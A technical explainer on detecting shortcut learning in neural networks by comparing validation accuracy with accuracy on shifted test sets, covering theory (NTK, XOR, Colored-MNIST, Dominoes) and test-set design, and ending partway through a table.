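# Detecting shortcut learning by comparing validation and test accuracy during training

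## What validation and test accuracy measure

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network solves its training examples using a pattern that has little to do with the intended task. The network can still appear to work well, because the pattern usually also holds in the data developers use to check it. One way to detect this is to measure accuracy throughout training on two sets of examples, one where the pattern holds and one where it no longer helps, and see whether the two accuracy curves diverge.

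*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network of three fully connected layers learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. Its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing on pictures where position no longer went with category, because it had learned a rule about position.

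Nothing in the training pictures ruled that out. At least three rules fit them: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People use shape because that is what they mean by "star", but the network received only pictures and labels. In *Shortcuts*, an essay for general readers in The Gradient, some of the same researchers conclude that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape over position. That is a little too strong. Geirhos and colleagues themselves note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, would by design have avoided the position rule.

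### Terms

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of labelled examples from the training set, measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and changes the weights to reduce the error. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits in batches of 50, and each epoch took 1,200 steps.

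A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, and an accuracy curve plots the accuracy of successive checkpoints. The seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can learn different rules.

The core feature is the property of the input that the model is meant to use for the intended task. For the stars and moons, it is shape. A shortcut is a regularity, such as position in that example, that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task and can fail elsewhere. Which feature is core depends on the task and can't be determined from the images alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) uses the example of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where waterbirds mostly appear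 against water. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the background is the core feature and the bird's markings are the distraction.

Steinmann and colleagues call the pattern in the data a "spurious correlation" and use "shortcut" only when a model relies on it. Other researchers write of confounders, or of Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading its questioners' faces. Below, "shortcut" means the pattern itself, whether or not any model uses it.

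*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition. A feature is spurious only if, during training, it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, and it no longer carries such information once the model is in use. Position in the star and moon pictures would not count as spurious under this definition, because shape already determines the label, yet the network used position. The looser definition is better here because the stricter one excludes redundant shortcuts, including this one, which is the clearest example of the problem.

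An example is shortcut-consistent if the shortcut gives its correct label (a star in the top right) and shortcut-conflicting if the shortcut gives a wrong one (a star in the top left). The correlation strength of a dataset is the fraction of its examples that are shortcut-consistent. A model that uses only the shortcut therefore has an accuracy equal to the dataset's correlation strength. For example, it scores 90% on a dataset with a correlation strength of 90%, and 50% on one with a strength of 50%.

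### Why a random split keeps the shortcut

A validation set consists of examples that are kept out of training but come from the same distribution as the training data. Developers usually make one by shuffling all their data and setting part of it aside, which gives both parts the same correlation strength, apart from chance variation. If 90% of the training pictures are shortcut-consistent, so are about 90% of the validation pictures, and a network that uses only the position rule scores about 90% on both. A larger validation set would measure this accuracy more precisely but would not show that it came from the shortcut.

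*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports that, on a medical benchmark, a classifier for pneumonia in children used only file-level information, such as traces in the file headers of how the dataset was assembled. In five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training pool into five parts and tests on each after training on the other four, its balanced accuracy was 0.992. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so guessing between two classes gives 0.5.) On the benchmark's official test split, the same kind of classifier scored 0.496. Anyone who had pooled and reshuffled the two splits could have put the same file signatures in both the new training and test sets, and might have reported a near-perfect diagnostic system that had no access to the images.

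Models with nearly identical validation accuracy can also behave quite differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary unseen photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pixelation is not a shortcut, but the result shows that accuracy on ordinary data hardly constrains how a model behaves once the data change. The researchers also found that language models differing only in their seeds relied to very different degrees on stereotypes linking gender and profession.

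Detecting a shortcut therefore requires examples on which it no longer helps the model. A shifted test set consists of unseen examples in which the shortcut has been removed, reversed or made uninformative. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses two such sets alongside the original test data. In the "balanced" set, the label and the distracting attribute are uncorrelated. In the "inverted" set, 95% of the images show combinations of label and attribute that were rare in training, so a model that relied only on the attribute would classify only about 5% of the images correctly.

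### Three differences in accuracy

When two accuracy curves separate, what the separation means depends on which two sets lie behind them. People often run three comparisons together.

The gap between training and validation accuracy measures ordinary overfitting. A large network can memorise individual training examples, but this does not help it on new ones. Shortcut use does not widen the gap, because the position rule works as well on unseen stars and moons as on the training ones, provided they appear in their usual positions.

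The gap between validation accuracy and accuracy on a separate test set from the same distribution measures the effects of selection and luck. Developers try many settings, or save many checkpoints, and keep whichever scores best on the validation set. Part of that score is luck, which doesn't carry over to a fresh test set. These selection effects are real but mostly small. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalyzed seven published collections of tuning experiments to measure how often the search settled on a configuration that was truly worse than one it had already found. Leaving aside searches that barely improved on their starting point, they found no such loss in about 60% of cases. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on test data than the configuration the search started with. They also cite a study of Kaggle competitions by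 Roelofs and colleagues, who found little sign of substantial overfitting even though contestants had repeatedly scored their models on the same public test set.

Validation accuracy against accuracy on a shifted test set is the comparison that bears on shortcuts. The gap at checkpoint $t$ is

$$G(t) = A_{\text{val}}(t) - A_{\text{shift}}(t),$$

where both accuracies belong to the same checkpoint. If a gap opens and later closes within one training run, the curves have re-synchronised.

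The other influences do not vanish from this number. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a model's errors on two test sets into three parts, and their split carries over to the gap. Write $A_D$ for the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of data from the training distribution, and $A_{D'}$ for the same on the shifted distribution. Then

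$$G = (A_{\text{val}} - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{\text{shift}}).$$

The left term is the increase in score from selecting on the validation set, plus the sampling error in that set. The right term is the sampling error in the shifted set. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 examples, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. The middle term is the real difference in accuracy between the two distributions, and any effect of a shortcut must be in this term.

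A gap between validation and test accuracy can have other causes too. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is evidence against selection as the cause, and the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images. Accuracy can therefore differ by ten points between two sets meant to be the same, even when no one has altered a shortcut.

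### What papers call these sets

The names of the two accuracies don't show which comparison a paper makes. *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) covers 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images. In 118, "validation" meant tuning the model, in 74 it meant testing the finished model, and in 9 it meant both. Recht and colleagues use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet because most researchers had developed and tested their models on the same images. Monin calls the two accuracies "source" and "clean".

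The usage in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) is easier to misread. The paper trains small transformers to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even, with the parity of the largest integer as one of the shortcuts. Its "val" set contains only examples consistent with the shortcut, and its "adv" set contains only examples that conflict with it. In the runs with the strongest shortcut, the training set has a correlation strength of 90%. A model that used only the shortcut would score 100% on "val" and 0% on "adv", a gap of 100 points. The same model would score 90% on a validation set that matched the training data, which would make the gap 90 points.

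From here on, "validation set" means unseen examples from the training distribution, with the same correlation between shortcut and label as in the training set. "Shifted test set" means unseen examples in which the shortcut no longer helps predict the label. A test set without this shift is called a "test set from the training distribution." "Held-out" applies to all three because it means only that the examples were not used for training.

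### Grokking

Grokking is when a network, long after fitting its training set, becomes more accurate on unseen data from the same distribution.

The term "grokking" comes from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, they trained a model on a random half of the equations for division modulo 97 and used the rest for validation. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) describes the same behaviour but uses "test" where *Grokking* uses "validation". This difference in wording has probably made it harder for people to distinguish grokking from shortcut learning.

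In grokking, training accuracy rises first and validation accuracy catches up much later. The network begins by memorising the training examples, and for a long time it fails on equations it has not seen. By contrast, when accuracy on a shifted test set rises late, validation accuracy is already high, because the network has found a rule that works on new examples, but only where the shortcut holds. Chou and Hoang, some of whose models improved late on shortcut-conflicting examples, call their setting related to grokking but distinct. They saw a continuum, with some runs learning the true rule quickly, some slowly and some never, and their analysis does not require a sudden jump.

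### The basic inference

A model that relies on the core feature should do about equally well on the validation set and the shifted test set, because both contain that feature. If a gap opens early in training, the model is probably using a pattern that holds only in the training distribution. The focus on early gaps reflects an expectation that shortcuts are often quick to learn, but the gap can also open later. In many of Monin's runs, the two accuracies moved together for a long stretch before a large gap opened, although the shortcut, a coloured pixel in the corner of the image, was present from the first step.

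The inference takes several things for granted:

- The validation set has the correlation strength of the training set.
- The shifted test set breaks the shortcut that the model in fact uses. Stars and moons of random size would defeat a rule that counts white pixels and leave the position rule untouched.
- The sets otherwise match, with equally clear images, equally reliable labels and the same mix of classes. Where they do not, a gap can have other causes.
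- The core feature is enough to label the shifted examples about as well as the validation examples.
- The gap is larger than selection and sampling error would produce.

Test accuracy also depends on how often the shortcut fails in the shifted test set. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) studies a classifier with two inputs, a noisy core feature and a shortcut. In one simulation, the shortcut gives the right label for 90% of training examples and the core feature for 77.5%, and with enough data the classifier learns to follow the shortcut. That classifier does worse than chance on a test set where the shortcut is right 35% of the time. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the classifier does better than the core feature would, and its test accuracy is only about five points below its validation accuracy.

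These assumptions do not justify the converse inference that a classifier with no gap has learned no shortcut. When Li makes the core feature perfectly reliable, the trained classifier still gives the shortcut some positive weight, but always less than it gives the core feature. The core feature therefore determines the prediction whenever the two disagree, so the classifier makes no errors on any test set, even one where the shortcut always indicates the wrong label.

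## Why a network may learn a shortcut before the task

In the star and moon pictures, a rule based on shape would have brought the training error to zero, just as the position rule did. The final error therefore can't explain why the network learned position instead of shape, so the explanation must lie in how the network changed during training.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. Suppose a network starts with small random weights and is trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Water fills a large part of most waterbird photographs, so a small change in the weights that respond to water improves the output for thousands of images. A webbed foot covers few pixels, and its position and size vary, so a similar change in the weights that respond to feet helps far fewer images. The weights for water therefore grow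 faster. Once the network uses them to classify most of the training images correctly, little error remains on those images, so the weights for feet change little from then on.

### How much faster

The theory of very wide networks puts numbers on this. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for each pair of training examples, how much a weight update on one changes the output for the other. In the limit of infinite width, the table stays constant during training, and the network's error splits into components that shrink independently. With a squared-error loss, component $i$ after training time $t$ is

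$$\langle v_i, y - f(t)\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i, y\rangle,$$

where $y$ is the list of correct labels, $f(t)$ the list of the network's outputs, $\eta$ the learning rate, $v_i$ an eigenvector of the kernel (a pattern of outputs across the training examples) and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalue. Suppose one component has ten times the eigenvalue of another. By the time only 5% of its error remains, 74% of the other's is still there.

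Shortcuts tend to have large eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues proved this for a linear network trained on clustered data, where the eigenvalue rises with a cluster's share of the examples and the examples consistent with the shortcut form the large clusters. They also mapped which pixels the leading components depended on in small convolutional networks, and found that these were the patch in images of digits with a patch in the corner and the background in photographs of birds.

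A formula for the first steps of training shows how the frequency of a shortcut trades off against its size. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed a two-layer network whose inputs are the sum of a core feature, a shortcut and noise. For two equally common classes and a correlation strength of $q$, their result implies that the shortcut's contribution to the output grows faster than the core feature's when

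$$(2q-1)\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2 > \lVert v_c\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert v_s\rVert$ and $\lVert v_c\rVert$ are the magnitudes of the shortcut and the core feature in the input. At a correlation strength of 90%, a shortcut needs to be only about 12% larger than the core feature to grow faster. At 60%, it needs to be more than twice as large. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reaches a condition of the same form. When Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, colour almost entirely determined its output up to the second epoch.

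### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls the two sides of that trade-off predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the probability that a feature indicates the correct label in the training data, which for a shortcut is the correlation strength. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

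To vary predictivity and availability separately, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. They turned each number into a vector of 100 values and added the two vectors to make the input. They could make a feature more available by multiplying its vector by a larger factor, which they call amplification. They could also make a feature less available by first passing it through random nonlinear layers, which the network then had to undo.

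If two noisy features both carry information about the label, the optimal classifier uses both, so some reliance on the shortcut is statistically correct. The researchers therefore defined shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's.

When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. A shortcut that predicted the label 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature biased the networks toward it, and the bias grew as the researchers added layers.

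Linear models showed little bias at the end of training. This is compatible with the finding by Lim and colleagues that linear networks learn shortcuts faster, which is about speed. Multiplying one input of a linear model by ten makes the model learn from it faster, but does not change the least-squares solution it eventually reaches. Lim and colleagues also found that shortcuts keep a large influence after a linear network has converged, but the best linear fit to the training data requires that influence, given how common the shortcut is and how much the examples vary. Availability therefore makes a linear model learn the shortcut sooner, and in a nonlinear model it can also change the final classifier.

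Hermann and colleagues derived the direction of the bias for a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Under several approximations, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the amplification and $\mu$ is a number that rises with predictivity. Since $\mu \approx 1.28$ at 90% predictivity and $\mu \approx 1.04$ at 85%, the less predictive feature needs about 24% more amplification to match the other. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which could be very small when the two products are nearly equal.

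The same pattern appears in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers. It relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. In bird photographs, they kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and raised the background's. Accuracy on shortcut-conflicting photographs fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on those photographs rose when they shrank the background or removed its colour. This result is the most useful because they changed availability directly.

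### A shortcut to XOR

These results compare features at the beginning or end of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a nonlinear network throughout training, on a task simple enough to allow a proof.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The shortcut is the third number, $x_3$, which equals the label in a fraction $q$ of the examples, where $q$ is the correlation strength. The other $d-3$ numbers are noise.

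The network has two layers and $p$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x).$$

Each neuron has a vector of input weights $w_j$ and an output weight $a_j$. All these weights start small, at a scale $\theta$, and change during training. Four neurons are enough to compute XOR exactly. Training uses online minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a fresh batch of examples at every step, so memorisation doesn't affect what follows.

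**Matching signs.** A neuron with a positive output weight pushes the prediction towards $+1$. It uses the shortcut well only if its weight on $x_3$, written $w_3$, is also positive, so that it responds more strongly when $x_3 = +1$. In about half the neurons, $w_3$ and the output weight start with opposite signs. In a very short initial phase, the gradient pulls each $w_3$ towards the sign of its neuron's output weight until the signs match in every neuron.

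**Exponential growth.** While the network's outputs are small, the gradient on $w_3$ is proportional to $a(q-\tfrac12)$. A larger output weight makes $w_3$ grow faster, and a larger $w_3$ makes the output weight grow faster. Up to constant factors, the change per step is

$$w_3^{(t+1)} - w_3^{(t)} \approx \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(a)\left(|w_3^{(t)}| + \theta\right).$$

The increase is proportional to the current size, as with compound interest, so growth is exponential.

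The weights for XOR grow at a similar proportional rate, but the constant part of their growth is smaller than the shortcut's by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms. With 100 input numbers, that is a factor of ten. The difference arises because a neuron learns about the combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ only from inputs where the rest of its input nearly cancels out, so that those two numbers determine whether the neuron is active. Few inputs meet this condition while the neuron's weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are small. Nothing suppresses the learning of XOR at this stage, but the shortcut has a large head start. By the end of the phase, the network's predictions on typical inputs follow $x_3$ alone.

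**Suppression.** For most of the remaining training, the shortcut slows the learning of XOR because it changes each example's margin $yf(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when it is also confident. With the logistic loss used here, an example with margin $\gamma$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$. Shortcut-consistent examples all have a margin close to a positive value $\bar\gamma$, which is half the average of $w_3^2$ over the neurons, and shortcut-conflicting examples have a margin close to $-\bar\gamma$. At $\bar\gamma = 3$, a consistent example contributes less than a tenth of what it did at the start.

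The consistent examples could teach the network XOR just as well as the conflicting ones, since the rule holds for both. But the network already classifies them confidently, so they have almost no effect on its weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the main term in the growth of the XOR weights shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, up to a factor of $w_3^2$. The conflicting examples still produce large gradients, but if there are few enough of them, the total is too small to matter. The shortcut's own growth slows too, following

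$$w_3^{(t+1)} - w_3^{(t)} \approx \eta\, w_3^{(t)}\left(q - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right),$$

which reaches zero when the network's confidence in the shortcut equals the correlation strength. For $q = 0.9$, this is at $\bar\gamma \approx 2.2$.

The main theorem covers what the paper calls a maximally strong correlation, where the share of conflicting examples, $1-q$, shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer. Earlier work had shown that when no shortcut is present, this kind of network learns XOR from roughly $d$ times a power of $\log d$ examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about that much training with the shortcut present, accuracy tends to 100% on consistent examples and 0% on conflicting ones. If the validation set had the training correlation and the test set contained only conflicting examples, the gap between validation and test accuracy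 would approach 100 percentage points.

The theorem does not rule out that the network would learn XOR with more training. It also requires the conflicting examples to become vanishingly rare, although the analysis of the early phases holds for any fixed correlation strength above 50%. The same phases appeared in a simulation with 100 input numbers, ten neurons and a correlation strength of 90%. In runs with weaker correlations, the network later learned XOR but also kept the shortcut.

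### The Dominoes experiment

The XOR shortcut is simpler than the task by construction. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested what happens when the shortcut is harder than the task. They made images by stacking two small pictures, with the core feature on the bottom and the shortcut on top. In one dataset, the bottom picture showed a coat or a dress, and the top showed a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the label.

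The researchers measured difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer of a trained network, they classified an image by comparing its internal representation with those of training images. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this classification no longer changes, so easy images have a low depth. The mean depth was 2.2 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 3.9 for clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 5.0 for Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST), and 6.8 for photographs of aeroplanes and cars (CIFAR-10). The easiest feature was a white patch in the corner of the images in one of two classes of Japanese characters, with a depth of 1.1.

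A ResNet-18 was trained four times on each of six combinations. In the shifted test set, the top half of each image was blanked out, and accuracy on these images was called core-only accuracy. Blanking removes the shortcut without reversing it, so a model that relied only on the shortcut would score about 50%.

| Shortcut (mean depth) | Core feature (mean depth) | Validation accuracy | Core-only accuracy | Gap in points |
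|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.12 ± 0.27% | 98.95 ± 0.30% | 0.2 |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.95 ± 0.05% | 50.75 ± 2.96% | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98.91 ± 0.16% | 98.30 ± 1.08% | 0.6 |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 99.97 ± 0.05% | 50.48 ± 2.64% | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.74 ± 0.07% | 99.50 ± 0.66% | 0.2 |
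| White patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.97 ± 0.04% | 68.78 ± 20.03% | 31.2 |

Validation accuracy was about 99% or higher in every row, so it can't be used to tell which models ignored the core feature. Without the shortcut, models trained with the harder CIFAR-10 shortcut still classified clothing almost perfectly, while those trained with the easier MNIST shortcut performed at about chance. MNIST digits were a harmful shortcut for clothing, but the models easily learned to classify them when the digits were the core feature and CIFAR-10 was the shortcut.

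In the last row, the two difficulties are close, and the result depended heavily on the seed. The network learned mostly the patch in some runs and mostly the digit in others, which is why the standard deviation is 20 points. The result of a single run could therefore have been misleading.

Murali and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier than the core feature for the model in question. In one of their examples, the position of a white patch, left or right, matches the label. A fully connected network can learn this shortcut, but a network that processes patches of the image separately and ignores their order cannot, so the shortcut is harmless for that network.

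Their rule fits these experiments well, but both halves of every domino predicted the label perfectly and differed only in availability. Availability decides the outcome when predictivity is equal, but both matter when it is not. If the core feature is noisy, a shortcut can also win because it is more predictive, as in the two-input classifier described earlier.

### Colour and digit in Colored-MNIST

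Colored-MNIST is a standard dataset for studying the order in which a network learns features, because it has one obvious shortcut, colour. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) uses a version in which the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, and the colour, red or green, matches the label for 90% of the images. The network learned colour rapidly at the start, and the digit became dominant only later.

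The researchers explain the early lead by how much each feature makes the images vary. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the total pixel variance, and differences between the two groups of digits for 16.6%. They argue that a network learns the directions of greatest variance first. A feature's share of the variance is another measure of its availability, with the advantage that one can calculate it before training.

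Adding random noise to the images during training strengthened the shortcut bias, although the noise was unrelated to colour or label. Using smaller batches weakened the bias.

Noise damages the weaker feature more, and here that is the digit. In a simplified model of the data, Li and colleagues show that a feature of strength $\beta$ is lost in noise of strength $\sigma$ if $\beta \le \sigma$. If the feature is stronger than the noise, its direction in the noisy data has a squared overlap of $1-\sigma^2/\beta^2$ with its original direction. With noise of strength 1, the squared overlap is 0.75 for a feature of strength 2 but only 0.31 for one of strength 1.2.

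For the effect of batch size, they use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when players copy whatever works. Each training example is a player. Its strategy is the direction in which it pulls the weights, either towards detecting the core feature or towards detecting the shortcut, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update. The account rests on several assumptions:

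- Each example has exactly one core feature and one shortcut.
- The network has already formed two separate groups of neurons, one for each feature, and the connections between the groups have a negligible effect in the long run.
- The two strategies pull in perpendicular directions with equal force, and the size and angle of each pull relative to the update stay constant.
- Examples move towards the strategy with the higher payoff, apart from a small, independent chance of switching at random.

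In this game, an example gains most when the others in its batch use the same strategy. If the network has learned the shortcut first, the core strategy can offer the higher payoff when every example adopts it, while the shortcut strategy is safer when the others use a mixture of the two. With full-batch training, each example's payoff depends on the average of the whole training set, and Li and colleagues prove that the population ends up at the shortcut, under certain limits on how far each group of neurons has trained. With small batches, the mixture varies, and some batches happen to contain many core-strategy examples, which do well together. Under similar conditions, the population then ends up at the core feature.

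The assumption of separate groups of neurons has some support. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of a network, with a penalty that favoured using few neurons, three of its 32 neurons handled the digit and a different one handled the colour. The other assumptions are harder to check, and one of them, a constant angle between each example's pull and the update, seems unlikely to hold in a real network. The researchers acknowledge that their random grouping of examples only approximates real mini-batches.

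The paper reports test accuracy of 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128, and takes the difference as a sign that smaller batches reduce shortcut bias. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test data came from the training distribution, which makes these figures validation accuracy in the sense used here. Since 90% of the images were shortcut-consistent, accuracy on the conflicting ones must be at least 71% with full-batch training and about 81% with small batches, but it could be higher in both cases. A shifted test set would have measured the difference directly. The paper's direct measurements of shortcut bias at different batch sizes support the claim better, though they come from a single simple dataset.

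### When the shortcut does not come first

Networks tend to learn the shortcut before the task, but the two stages can overlap. Even in the XOR model, the weights for XOR are already growing while the shortcut becomes dominant. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this agrees with experiments by Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in which learning did not always separate into a shortcut phase and a task phase.

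A network can also come to rely on a shortcut late in training, for instance when the training data change. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 with texture as the shortcut. When texture was an unreliable predictor of the label early in training, the networks chose the label that matched the texture in only 6.8% of cases, and their accuracy on images whose texture pointed to the wrong label was 30.5%. After one more epoch of training on data in which texture was highly predictive, they chose the label that matched the texture in 82.7% of cases, and their accuracy on the conflicting images was 4.7%. By 48 epochs, the networks relied almost entirely on texture, regardless of their early training.

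The late gaps in Monin's runs show that this can happen without any change in the data. Availability may be part of the reason, because the coloured pixel predicts the label perfectly but takes up almost none of the image.

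## Building a test set that exposes the shortcut

A shifted test set is useful only if it breaks the regularity that the network has learned. When researchers add a shortcut themselves, they know what to break. With ordinary data, someone has to guess first. The steps are:

1. Name the suspected shortcut precisely enough to label every example with its value. "The background" is too vague, but "water or land behind the bird" will do.
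2. Choose how to break it. The options are to remove the shortcut, reverse it, randomise it, show it without the core feature, or collect data from a source where it probably doesn't hold.
3. Keep everything else the same as in the validation set, ideally by reusing the same underlying examples and changing only the shortcut.
4. Decide on the number of examples before seeing any results.
5. Make a second shifted set and leave it alone until training is over.

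Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the third step in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They fine-tuned six language models to grade solutions to maths problems as right or wrong. Each solution was followed by a one-sentence opinion of it: correct, incorrect or unsure. In training, the "incorrect" opinion followed 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. Their three test sets contained the same 2,600 solutions, half of them right, and differed only in which opinion followed which solution. Any difference in accuracy between the sets therefore comes from the opinions.

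Their other task, telling attorneys from paralegals in short biographies with gender as the shortcut, was harder to match because there were few biographies of male paralegals. The researchers had a language model change the gender in some of the texts. Editing can leave traces, so editing only the paralegals' biographies might have created a new shortcut. To avoid this, they balanced the number of edited biographies across the two classes. They also had a second language model judge each edit and discarded rewrites whose length had changed too much.

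Generated test examples carry another risk if the training data also contain generated examples. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a test that uses a generator to change the view from which each X-ray appears to have been taken and compares a classifier's predictions before and after the change. If the same generator had produced training images, the classifier could look robust just by learning to handle that generator's edits.

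The size that matters is the number of shortcut-conflicting examples. In the maths test set that matched the training data, only 130 of the 2,600 solutions conflicted with the rule "wrong if the opinion is 'incorrect', otherwise right". A 95% confidence interval for accuracy on 130 examples can extend almost nine percentage points either way. In the reversed set, 2,470 solutions conflicted with the rule, which brings this down to about two points. (The fully consistent and fully conflicting sets of Chou and Hoang, with 2,048 examples each, give similar precision.)

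The second set is necessary because developers who watch the shifted accuracy during training will be tempted to use it to choose settings or checkpoints, which introduces the selection effects described earlier. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) used images in which an artificial shortcut was equally common in both classes to decide when to stop training, then measured performance on separate test images.

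It also helps if the second set breaks the shortcut differently. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), a model fitted to data with a reversed correlation scored exceptionally well on such data, but only by relying on the reversed shortcut. Tuning on a reversed set can have the same effect, which a second set without the shortcut would reveal but another reversed set would not.

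### A worked example: lines and noise in CIFAR-10

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) added artificial shortcuts to CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained networks to distinguish the two classes in each of the 45 possible pairs and averaged ten runs per pair.

The "local" shortcut was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. It simulated artifacts like a marker in the corner of an X-ray. The "global" shortcut was a faint pattern of random noise over the whole image, fixed for each class, similar to the subtle distortion a camera lens might add. In each case, a randomly chosen 30% of the training images and 30% of the validation images carried the shortcut.

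They then made three versions of the CIFAR-10 test images for each shortcut. Every image carried the shortcut of its own class in the congruent set and the shortcut of the other class in the incongruent set. The neutral set contained the original images.

To see what these sets can distinguish, suppose that a network can recognise the objects 95% of the time. Its accuracy on each set would depend on the rule it follows:

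| Rule | Validation | Congruent | Incongruent | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Line only, guessing if there is none | 65% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Line if there is one, otherwise object | 96.5% | 100% | 0% | 95% |

The last rule is the most dangerous of the three because it gives the highest validation accuracy and its gap would be only 1.5 points on a neutral test set, compared with 96.5 points on the incongruent set.

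After ordinary training, the networks had very high accuracy on congruent images and low accuracy on incongruent ones. They must also have learned a lot about the objects, since most training images had no shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues then repeated the training but gave less weight to images that a very small network could classify confidently, which were mostly the ones with shortcuts. Accuracy became similarly high on all three test sets. This shows that the misleading lines and noise had not made the objects unrecognisable, which is a useful check on the test set.

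The congruent set should not replace the validation set when calculating the gap because, like Chou and Hoang's fully consistent set, it would exaggerate the gap.

### What each design predicts

The table below gives the accuracy that a model relying only on the shortcut would get on a binary task with equally common classes.

| Design | Accuracy of a pure shortcut user | What the design confuses or misses |
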